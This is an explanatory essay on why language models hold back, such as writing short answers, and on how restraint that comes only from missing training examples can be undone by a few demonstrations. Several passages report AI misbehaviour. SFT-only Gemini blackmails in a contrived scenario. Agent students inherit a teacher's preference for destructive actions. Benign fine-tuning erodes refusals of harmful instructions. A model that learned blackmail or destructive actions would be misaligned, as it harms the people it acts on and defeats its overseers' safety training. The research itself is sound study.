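# Model restraint that rests only on missing training examples, and how easily it is undone

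## Four reasons a model may hold back

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Repeating this step, with each chosen token added to the text, produces a whole response. Companies train these models in several stages to work as assistants, and the assistants often hold back. They write three paragraphs where ten would help, decline a request, or hand a job back to the user half finished.

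A model sometimes holds back because of a policy, or even good judgment. In other cases it holds back only because no training example showed it doing otherwise, and a little further training may be enough to end the restraint. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how each stage of training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs.

### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages on selected text took about 47 days, and everything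 afterwards took about nine. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort, since web pages contain both. It assigns some probability to a very wide range of things people write, including very long articles.

Post-training is all the training that follows and shapes how the model behaves. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which developers collect prompts with example responses, called demonstrations. Training then minimizes

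−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration and π is the probability the model gives it. Nothing in this formula mentions the responses that the developers left out. Those responses lose probability anyway, as Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. Responses that resemble the demonstration get some lift from it, at least early on, while the rest sink.

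Preference training uses a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap between their probabilities relative to the starting model. Unlike SFT, preference training therefore also teaches the model what to avoid. But Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to whatever the model favored before, which may be neither response in the pair.

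Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written answers. The model generates its own responses, a grader scores them (often a program that checks a final answer), and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A response that the model never generates never gets a score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)

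If a model never produces a correct answer during training, RL has no correct answer to reward. RL also can't penalize behavior that never occurs. If a model never writes a 10,000-word article during training, RL cannot have punished it for writing one.

Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is further training of an already trained model by any of these methods, and it need not change most of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, W′ = W + BA, so that only A and B change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the total at about 3 million for an 8-billion-parameter model. With enough rank (thicker matrices), LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT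 datasets.

Much smaller updates can work too. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used RL to raise a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on grade-school math problems while training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Nobody can fit a method for solving word problems into 26 bytes, so the ability must have been there already. (How much of it was hidden is less clear. The same paper also lists an 88.2% baseline for the untrained model, taken from earlier work, so part of the gain may come down to prompting or answer format.)

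SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration does not show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental details along with the useful structure. The length of an answer is one such detail.

### Where the question comes from

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that post-training mostly selects among existing abilities. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, meaning post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

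"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training or RL. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. If post-training works by selecting some of the base model's existing behaviors, any behaviors it leaves unselected may remain in the model.

The strongest form of the hypothesis has not held up. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training on 1,000 task-specific examples greatly outperformed training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. On math, the LIMA-style model won more head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o despite giving many wrong answers, which suggests that style influenced the judgments. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training reduced the information available at the point of answering in some models,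 so its effects can go beyond format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has since restated the hypothesis in terms of program length.

Restraint by omission, however, requires only that the model already had the ability to perform the behavior in question, so it can occur even if "almost entirely" is an overstatement.

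### One short article, four explanations

Suppose a user asks a model for a 10,000-word article on the history of Rome and gets a complete article of only 1,800 words, with a closing paragraph. Why did the model write so little?

The model may be unable to write the longer article, an incapacity that only looks like restraint. Past a few thousand words, it loses track of what it was saying or repeats itself, however the request is worded.

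Or the model may be able to write the article, but every answer in its SFT data was shorter than 2,000 words, so it ends its own answers around that length. This is restraint by omission. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) traced a limit of about this size in the models of the time to the lengths of SFT answers.

Trained avoidance comes from training that actively discourages a behavior. For example, a model may avoid writing very long texts because its training data answered requests for them with an alternative, perhaps an outline and an offer to continue, or because a reward favored the shorter of two articles.

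Finally, the article may be short because of a learned value, such as an aversion to padding. A value here is a disposition that guides the model in cases unlike its training examples and is consistent with the model's stated reasons. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A model with an aversion to padding would stop at 1,800 words if it ran out of material there, and it would also trim a bloated email.

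These explanations make different predictions about what happens next.

| Source | Asked again many times | Shown one long example in the prompt | Trained on a few long examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | No coherent long article | No longer, or longer and incoherent | Little change |
| Omission | Mostly short, occasionally much longer | Clearly longer | Long articles, including on new topics |
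| Trained avoidance | Short, often with the same refusal or offer | Often still the trained alternative | Probably longer, sooner if the avoidance had little training behind it |
| Learned value | Short, unless the user gives a good reason for length | Longer if the example shows how to fill the space usefully | Longer, perhaps still without padding |

The predictions for a learned value are the most speculative, because a value could be real and still be so shallow that a few training examples would overwrite it.

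Asking again is the easiest test, and results on math problems give it some support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong when it gave its most probable answer, but got right after RL. The model from before RL solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. However, these abilities were not very hard to bring out, since a single sample succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

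Rarer behaviors are much easier to miss. A behavior with a 1-in-64 chance of appearing on each attempt will be absent from all eight attempts about 88% of the time, and from all 64 attempts about 37% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses eight attempts, and counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight and got every one wrong. The requirement to finish is a good one and also applies to the article, because a text that breaks off mid-sentence has probably hit an output cap, which is not one of the four explanations.

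Post-training has already narrowed the finished assistant's output probabilities, so getting only short articles over many requests is weak evidence that the model can't write longer ones. The base model gives better evidence where it is available, though even there *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating success over many samples as a perfect measure of what a model can do.

Adding a long example to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the model then writes a coherent 10,000-word article, it was already able to, which rules out inability as the reason it held back. If the article stays short, the result is less informative, because either inability or a firmly trained habit would produce it.

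Training on a few examples can be very effective. Zhou and colleagues first trained their model on 1,000 examples, none of them multi-turn conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. When they retrained from the base model with 30 dialogues added, failures fell to 1 in 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model conversation from scratch.

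The inference weakens with more training, because training can also build abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a study of RL for agents that search for information, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts cannot rule out a rare ability, but this looks more like learning than the release of an ability the model already had. If a model writes a long article after training on a handful of examples, that suggests it had held back only because such examples were missing. After a long course of training, it may instead have learned the ability.

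None of the three tests cleanly separates omission from trained avoidance, because a few examples may undo both. Telling them apart requires checking whether the training data contain the request. If nobody in the data asks for 10,000 words, the model's short article is an omission. If people do ask and the demonstrated responses are 1,500 words long, the data contain an alternative to the long article, whether or not anyone intended that.

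In real cases, these reasons occur together. Bai and colleagues note that many SFT datasets consist of older models' outputs and inherit their length limits, which is one way a long request can be paired with a short answer. They also saw refusals become more common as the requested length grew past 10,000 words, so some of the shortfall at those lengths came from models declining the request.

Developers' intentions are a poor guide as well. Ettinger and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3, who wanted concise answers from one version of their model, filtered the chat portion of their preference data so that the preferred and rejected responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The brevity was deliberate, but the filter worked by removing examples that would have rewarded length, which makes it closer to omission than the stated goal would suggest.

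### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The missing examples described so far make a model do less, as when a lack of demonstrations of long articles produces something that looks like restraint. Missing examples can also make a model do more. A coverage gap is a kind of situation in which training never demonstrated restraint, so the model may fail to hold back there and give a harmful answer.

LIMA's training set shows how this happens. It contained 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice, each with a reply that refused at least in part and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues observed that it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. In one of their examples, the model recommended a sedative to a user who complained that a neighbor's dog kept waking the baby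 and asked what to slip into the dog's food.

The reply opens in the first person, like a forum post by someone who had quieted dogs this way before. The researchers had filtered first-person answers out of their Stack Exchange examples, so the reply reads like the pretraining prior, the behavior a model falls back on where post-training has taught it nothing specific, though a single reply is weak evidence. The other training examples probably contributed too, because the question looks like an ordinary request for household advice, and LIMA's training set held hundreds of helpful answers to ordinary questions and only 13 refusals.

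Developers can look for an omission by requesting the behavior and seeing whether it appears. A coverage gap is harder to find because someone has to think of the situation first. Filling an omission can also create a coverage gap. Thirty added dialogues taught LIMA to hold a conversation, but if none of them contained a refusal, LIMA had no example of restraint in a later turn, such as the fifth.

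## How missing examples suppress a behavior, and when they do not

SFT can make a response rarer without penalizing it because of how a network turns scores into probabilities. For the same reason, a behavior that faded this way can come back after a few training examples.

### Losing probability without a penalty

Suppose a model picks one response from a fixed set. (Real models pick one token at a time, and the same algebra applies at every token.) The network gives each response i a score zᵢ, its logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

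pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When response y is the demonstration, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − tᵢ, where the target tᵢ is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other. Gradient descent with step size η moves each logit against that derivative:

Δzᵢ = η (tᵢ − pᵢ)

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats this difference between target and prediction as a force and follows its effects on other responses. The force pushes the demonstrated response's logit up. Any response without a demonstration has a target of 0, so its logit falls by η times its own probability, which means that more probable responses fall further.

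Suppose a model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. We train it only on short answers, with a step size of 1 and two logits that move independently. The long answer's probability falls to 14% after one step, 4% after ten, and 0.5% after 98. Each further halving takes twice as many steps as the one before, because the reciprocal of the probability grows by about 2 per step. Getting down to one in a billion would take about half a billion steps.

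If the same model is then trained on the long answer, the first example raises that answer's probability from 0.5% to 3.5%. The second raises it to 20%, which reverses the effect of the 98 earlier examples, and the third raises it to about 55%.

The asymmetry arises because less probable examples produce larger updates. When the model gives the short answer 99.5% of the time, one more short example moves each logit by 0.005, while a long example moves each by 0.995, about 200 times as far. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which deals with confident errors after post-training, describes the same shrinking of updates in SFT generally, where the gradient on a demonstrated token is proportional to one minus its probability. Omission therefore suppresses a behavior mainly while it is still common, and has almost no further effect once it is rare. Even if the long answer's probability had fallen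 to one in a billion, 11 long examples would raise it past 50%.

The step counts don't predict how many steps a real model would need, because they depend on the step size. At 0.01, both directions take about a hundred times as many steps, though the ratio between them hardly changes. The toy's logits also move independently, which is a bigger simplification. A real model computes all of its logits from the same weights, so training on one response also changes the logits of similar responses.

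Ren measured this in six small language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He trained them on 5,000 demonstrations and tracked the probability of 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Paraphrases of the demonstration became more likely at first, then less likely once the model was confident of the demonstration itself. Ungrammatical text became steadily less likely. Good answers to *other* training questions kept becoming more likely, even though they did not fit the prompt.

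Training on demonstrations that resemble a missing response can therefore make that response more likely. A long article opens much like a short one, so training on short articles may well strengthen most of what goes into writing a long one and weaken only the tendency to continue past the usual stopping point. That would make long articles even easier to recover than the toy example suggests, but it also means that missing examples do not always suppress a behavior.

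### How much an absence should count

In Bayesian terms, the question is what a learner should conclude from never seeing something. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, test one answer, the size principle, which they credit to Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Suppose each example is drawn at random from a set h with |h| members. Each member then has probability 1/|h| of being drawn, and n independent examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ, provided they all belong to h. If two sets of different sizes both contain every example so far, the smaller one gives those examples a higher probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows by the same factor with each new example that both sets contain.

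For example, if answer lengths are uniformly distributed up to a limit of either 2,000 or 10,000 words, any particular length up to 2,000 words is five times as probable under the lower limit. So n such short examples favor the lower limit by a factor of 5ⁿ, which is 3,125 to 1 after five examples and almost 10 million to 1 after ten. A single 6,000-word example rules out the lower limit, because its probability under that limit is zero.

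The ideal learner also shows slow accumulation and sudden reversal, but it becomes far more certain than the toy model. After 98 short examples, its odds in favor of the lower limit are a 69-digit number to one, while the toy model still gives a long answer one time in 200.

*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) reaches a similar rule by way of code length. A learner should adopt a restriction when it shortens the description of the data by more than the restriction costs to state. The 2,000-word limit saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per example, so a limit that takes 20 bits to state pays for itself by the ninth example. Cross-entropy loss is itself a code length, which is some reason to expect SFT to pick up restrictions of this kind. (The loss includes no charge for stating them, so the parallel is imperfect.)

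It is unclear whether language models follow the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths tested it on people's judgments of similarity. The correlations nearly always had the predicted sign, but the strength of the effect varied widely, for reasons they could not identify. For language models, it is safer to use the principle to judge what the data support than to explain what training does.

It also depends on assumptions that training data often violate. One is that the limit has no exceptions. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), which models how people learn that a phrasing is unacceptable, relaxes this assumption by allowing for production errors. If one example in a thousand broke the 2,000-word limit by mistake and could then have any length up to 10,000 words, a 6,000-word example would favor the higher limit by only 1,000 to 1, and it would take three long examples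 to outweigh ten short ones.

Another assumption is that the examples are a random sample of what is allowed. If developers kept only short answers because long ones cost more to write, a learner who knew that would conclude nothing about whether long answers are allowed. *From Novel Combinations* notes that how much a learner can infer from an absence depends on how it expects examples to arise and how strongly it expected the missing form. Its model therefore includes the probability that a situation calls for the form at all.

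In a simple model, if a behavior would appear in a fraction f of examples when permitted, then n examples without it favor a prohibition by a factor of (1/(1 − f))ⁿ. A thousand such examples give odds of about 23,000 to 1 if f is 1%, but only 1.1 to 1 if f is 0.01%. If no prompt in the data calls for the behavior, f is zero, and its absence provides no evidence of a prohibition, however large the dataset is.

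### What a penalty adds

Training a model to avoid a response can include penalizing that response directly, through preference training or RL, which reverses the sign of the update. Penalizing a response with probability p lowers its logit by η(1 − p) and raises the logit of every other response j by ηpⱼ.

In the two-response toy model, three penalties take the long answer from 20% to 0.1%, and ten take it below one in a billion. The push from each penalty does not weaken as the response becomes rarer. Undoing this suppression takes about as many examples as creating it did. After ten penalties, ten demonstrations of the long answer bring it back to 27%. Ten is still very few, but it takes only two demonstrations to undo the suppression from 98 steps of omission.

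Penalizing an unlikely answer can also make other, unpenalized answers less likely, a side effect that Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives a short answer 70% of the time, a medium one 29.5% and a long one 0.5%, and a single update with step size 1 penalizes the long answer. The long answer falls to 0.1%, the medium one falls to 22%, and the short one rises to 78%. Nearly all of the short answer's gain comes from the medium answer.

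This happens because every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely response gains the most and the less likely ones lose probability to it. This squeezing is worse when the penalized response is rarer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing also occurs in RL on math problems, where it makes a model less likely to try unusual solutions.

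DPO pairs each penalty with a reward for the preferred response, and in a one-token example the combination cancels the squeeze. Ren argues that this cancellation weakens in longer responses because, after the first word where the preferred and rejected responses differ, the reward and penalty apply to different contexts. In his test with a 16-token vocabulary, rewards alone made the model's distributions flatter, while rewards paired with penalties made them more peaked. In Ren's derivation, DPO also gives each pair less weight as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one, a limit that the toy example lacks.

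Squeezing makes a model's restraint harder to explain. In the example above, the medium answer lost a quarter of its probability. Someone searching the training data would find nothing against medium answers, so the drop would look just like restraint by omission.

### Do later stages fill the gaps?

Most companies continue training after SFT, so gaps in the demonstrations matter less if RL fills them in. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) examined this by training the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the rest of post-training.

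Some tests posed ethical dilemmas, and others measured unsafe replies to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. One asked the model to speed up a program and checked whether it cheated on the timing. Automated graders also looked for unwanted behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" across the evaluations, which surprised the researchers.

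This suggests that, in Gemini at least, RL leaves most of these properties as pretraining and SFT set them, but it doesn't show that RL can't change them. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL might just be bad, and the researchers warn against extending the result to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

Another reader asked which properties come from pretraining and which from SFT. That question matters more here because the comparison has no arm without SFT. A trait that both versions share might come from the demonstrations, or it might come from pretraining and be something the demonstrations did not change.

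### Deleting the examples

Engels and Nanda (2026) report in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that trying to remove a behavior by deleting the training examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. Deletion should work if missing examples suppress a behavior.

The study examined three traits of SFT-only Gemini. When told repeatedly that it was wrong, the model expressed distress, which a grader scored from 0 to 10. When given 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026, it sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026. In a contrived scenario that gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail, it sometimes did so.

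To find the source of these traits, Engels and Nanda kept the prompts fixed and varied which model answered them. They drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, the open model family whose training Ettinger and colleagues documented, and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

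When trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the model still doubted the date and still blackmailed. When trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts, both traits largely went away, so the answers must have made the difference. Distress, however, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and which model wrote the answers made little difference.

To test deletion, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. They then compared two ways of removing Gemini's answers to those prompts while keeping its answers to all the others.

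| Change to the selected prompts | Date mentions (734): doubts about the date | Roleplay (540): blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's answers with Olmo's | Trait removed | Trait removed |
| Delete the prompts and their answers | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

In the reverse experiment, using Gemini's answers on only the selected prompts, and Olmo's on everything else, was enough to produce the trait. These subsets, 5% to 7% of the data, could therefore either cause or prevent the trait, but deleting them had almost no effect. Engels and Nanda attribute this to adjacent behavior that "leaks in" from the remaining examples.

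The update rule explains why replacing an answer differs from deleting its prompt. When Olmo's answer replaces Gemini's, training makes Olmo's answer more likely on that prompt and a Gemini-style answer, which no longer has a demonstration, less likely, as in the toy example. A deleted prompt contributes nothing to the loss, so it doesn't make either answer more or less likely. The model's behavior on such prompts then depends on what it learned from the rest of the data, all of which still had Gemini's answers.

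How the leak works is less clear. Engels and Nanda started with seven hypotheses and ruled out only some of them. The remaining examples may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses. Training may instead steer the model toward a whole persona, the kind of assistant that would have written those examples, and that persona happens to doubt dates. A simple version of the persona idea, in which the model varies only in how Gemini-like it is overall, fits the results poorly because the three traits responded differently to the same changes.

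Google DeepMind also considered underspecification, where the SFT prompts give too little information about a situation and the model falls back on its pretraining prior. Filtering cannot fix that, because it only removes more information. A reader replied with a quick check, which found that Google's open Gemma models did not doubt the date much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did. Some of the doubt may therefore come from pretraining on older text. If so, demonstrations can still override it, as Olmo's answers did when used to train a Gemini base model.

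The blackmail result deserves more caution than the one about dates. Doubts about the date rose smoothly as the researchers mixed in a larger random share of Gemini's answers, and only the date subset had a special effect. Blackmail was noisier and changed with almost every subset they tried. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mix, raised it. Engels and Nanda think Gemini blackmails because it likes to roleplay, but if nearly any small set of Gemini's answers has this effect, the roleplay subset is not very special. Their work is also preliminary, and they note that replacing an answer is a bigger intervention than deleting one.

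Research on agents also found that a preference can transfer when a dataset has almost no overt examples left to filter out. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on records of a teacher model that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the overt cases. An additional check by a language model found only one more record to remove out of 1,200. Transfer of the destructive preference averaged 41.8% over three training runs after this check, compared with 35.5% before it. The increase means little because results varied widely between runs.

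### Why harmless examples teach compliance

The deletion experiments suggest that leaving help with harmful requests out of a model's demonstrations does not make the model reluctant to give it, and the reason lies in the loss function.

A model trained on harmless questions with helpful answers could learn to answer every request, or it could learn to answer harmless requests and refuse the rest. Both rules predict the same answer to every prompt in the dataset, so even a million such examples would not favor either one. The size principle does not favor the second rule, although that rule covers fewer requests, because SFT trains the model to predict the answer *given* the prompt, and the developers supply the prompts. Which rule the model learns depends on its prior and on how training generalizes.

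A request for dangerous instructions looks a lot like a request for useful ones, so an update that makes the model begin a helpful answer to the useful request will usually generalize to the dangerous one. Ren observed this kind of spread in answers to other training questions, which kept gaining probability even on prompts they did not fit.

If every example in the data is a helpful answer, refusal never appears, like the long answer in the toy model. Training lowers the logit of refusal on each training prompt in proportion to the probability of refusal there, and some of that decrease carries over to harmful prompts through the shared weights. Omitting refusals therefore suppresses restraint, by weakening whatever tendency to refuse the base model has from pretraining.

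Studies of fine-tuned models support this. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that SFT on entirely benign data weakens a model's safety training, though less than SFT on harmful examples does. Other researchers found the same in agents that write code or browse the web: training on ordinary tasks made them more capable, more likely to carry out harmful instructions and less likely to refuse. The benign data contained no examples of helping with harmful requests, yet compliance displaced a restraint the models had already learned. This is, if anything, a harder test than using a base model with no safety training.

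However, patterns in demonstrations do not always spread to other kinds of questions. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box. On questions outside math, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response also began with a sentence saying the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

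A plausible reason for the difference is variety. The boxed examples were all about math, so "box the answer to a math problem" fit them, and boxing looks odd in a reply about gifts. Helpful answers in an SFT dataset usually cover many subjects, and nothing in their content suggests a limit that would exclude harmful requests. But variety can't fully explain the difference. De la Fuente and Conmy also tried an opening sentence that didn't mention boxes and said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, and boxing outside math still rose to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this result. Reading a dataset is evidently an unreliable way to predict how broadly a model will generalize its patterns.

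### When a gap suppresses

Missing examples suppress a behavior only if the training data include situations where the behavior could have appeared and show something else instead. For example, any open-ended prompt could get a long answer, so each one paired with a short answer trains the model slightly against long ones. Blackmail would rarely come up in a dataset of questions and answers, so its absence there does little to suppress it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) revisits the misconduct of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. Those models may have had a similar gap in their training data.

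For missing examples to suppress a behavior, the most similar remaining examples also have to teach the model to do something else. If nobody in the data asks for a 10,000-word article, a model asked for one will tend to stop early, as it learned to do on every other prompt. The same kind of generalization from remaining examples kept Gemini doubting the date after researchers had deleted the relevant examples. Developers who want to suppress a behavior by leaving it out therefore have to examine the data they keep at least as closely as the data they remove.

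When no demonstration resembles the situation, the model's behavior depends on its pretraining prior. A behavior that was rare in pretraining text may stay rare even without filtering. Comparing the trained model with its base model, or with a version trained on the unfiltered data, helps show whether the filter had an effect. If the behavior is equally rare in all of them, the missing examples did not suppress it.

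Omission also suppresses a response in proportion to how likely the response already is, so it works well on common habits and poorly on rare ones. In the toy model, cutting a response from 20% to 10% takes about three steps, while cutting one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 5,000 steps. Omission therefore does little to reduce a dangerous action that a model takes once in 10,000 attempts, and an agent that makes millions of attempts would still take it hundreds of times.

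## Short answers and short reasoning

Length is a good place to look for restraint that comes only from missing training examples, because words are easy to count and a request for 10,000 of them leaves little doubt about whether a model is holding back. The LongWriter experiments, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, are still the clearest case.

### The 2,000-word ceiling

The researchers wrote eight instructions, four in English and four in Chinese, and made six versions of each, requesting lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. They tested four open and four proprietary models. Average output leveled off at around 2,000 words, even when the prompt asked for more. This affected real users, since more than 1% of the prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, explicitly ask for more than 2,000 words.

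To find the cause, Bai and colleagues started with the base model GLM-4-9B and 180,000 chat demonstrations. For each of three length limits, they removed every demonstration with a longer answer and trained the base model on the rest.

| Longest answer left in the data | Demonstrations kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
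| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only 1.9% of the data, or some 3,400 examples, and doubled the longest output. The size of the dataset can't explain that. (The 500-word result is less clean, because that cap removed 28% of the data and there was no comparison model that lost a random 28%.)

Deleting examples worked here, probably because every remaining example, whatever its subject, ended before the cap. Deletion had almost no effect on Gemini's doubts about the date.

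Under the size principle, one long example is enough to refute a strict limit on length, but GLM-4-9B still wrote short answers after training on a full dataset of 180,000 examples, roughly 180 of which had answers longer than 2,000 words. It scored zero for length on requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, which means that it never wrote even a third of what the prompt asked for.

### Adding long examples

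Bai and colleagues needed long demonstrations, but no model would write them in a single response. They had GPT-4o plan each article, with a word count for every paragraph, and then write the paragraphs one at a time with the earlier text provided. GPT-4o reached about 20,000 words this way. Its quality score fell only from 91.8 to 91.6 out of 100, although the texts were slightly less coherent and sometimes repeated themselves. GPT-4o could evidently write all the parts of a long article, but it did not keep going within a single response.

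This produced 6,000 long answers, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words. The researchers mixed them with the 180,000 ordinary examples and trained GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, again from the base models. Both could then write answers of 10,000 to 20,000 words. On the longest requests, GLM's length score rose from 0 to 80.3 out of 100. On requests for under 500 words, the score stayed at about 84, so the model had not become wordier across the board.

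GPT-4o, instructed to ignore length, scored the new GLM model's writing quality at 82.3, against 77.1 for the same model trained without the long examples. Most of that gain was in "breadth and depth", where a longer text has an obvious advantage, so the judge may not have ignored length entirely. GLM's official chat model, which had more post-training, scored higher, at 85.5. A round of DPO raised the new model's score to 85.4.

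Long text alone was not enough. In one variant, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 long passages from pretraining data, mostly web pages, and had a model write an instruction for each. Training on these left the length score for the longest requests at zero and lowered overall quality to 70.0. They attribute this to messy source texts and instructions that did not resemble what users write.

Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, got better results from invented instructions when they added explicit length requirements. On requests for 2,000 to 8,000 words, training on this data raised the length score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 3.4 to 58.3. The same data made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself, and its quality score fell from 79 to 43. The useful demonstration seems to be a request for length followed by a good answer of that length,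 though the result still depends on the model.

### Fewer examples, or the model's own

Later work needed much less data. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that 71% of LongWriter's prompts didn't state a length, and that some answers were far shorter than requested. One answer was about 16,000 words long when the prompt specified 50,000. They removed both kinds of example, which left 666.

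Training Qwen2-7B-Instruct on those 666 examples for four passes raised its length score, averaged over short and long requests, from 48.9 to 70.4 and lowered its quality score from 85.9 to 82.8. Adding 13,000 ordinary examples brought length to 75.6 and quality to 83.4. Training on the unfiltered 6,000, mixed with as many ordinary examples, raised length to only 52.8 and lowered quality more. With GLM's chat model, the filtered recipe nearly matched LongWriter (77.4 against 78.6) using under 4% as many training instances.

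Filtering explains only part of that saving. LongWriter started from a base model, so most of its training had to be on general chat, while Chen and colleagues started from finished assistants. But finished assistants are the right models for testing restraint by omission, and a few hundred examples removed most of their restraint.

Quan and colleagues went further and lengthened a model's output without using long text from people or a stronger model. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer a prompt, expand the first half of its answer, and then use that expansion as a pattern for expanding the rest, which made the answer about twice as long. They trained the model to produce the longer version directly and repeated the cycle. After three rounds, typical output had grown from 1,000 words to about 8,000.

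The final model's length score rose from 3.4 to 60.5, and its quality score from 81.7 to 85.8. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.9 to 72.5. (Llama-3.1-8B's fell more, from 69.7 to 67.0.) Training data stitched together from several responses can break the length ceiling, even when all of them come from models that have that ceiling. Bai and colleagues had argued that data from existing models could not do this, but their argument holds only for single responses. All the long text came from the model itself, which is strong evidence that the model could already write at that length.

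RL can also raise the length ceiling without any demonstrations. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with rewards for length, writing quality and format. A text that was too short earned partial credit in proportion to its length. The model therefore didn't have to produce a complete long article by chance before it could learn, because a slightly longer attempt already earned more credit than shorter ones.

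On a set of 100 writing prompts, the resulting model was rated 1,221, compared with 964 for the same base model after SFT on ordinary chats and LongWriter's examples. This advantage depended on the model planning in a reasoning section before it wrote, and without that section the RL model was rated 668.

The most direct evidence involves no training. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for a 100-chapter story of about 20,000 words and got an average of 445 words. They then changed how the software picked tokens from the model's output. The new method blocked the end-of-text token until the last chapter, blocked sign-offs such as "I hope these…", and made the next chapter's title more likely once a chapter had reached its planned length. With the same weights, the model wrote 15,651 words on average, and the judged quality stayed at 86.7%.

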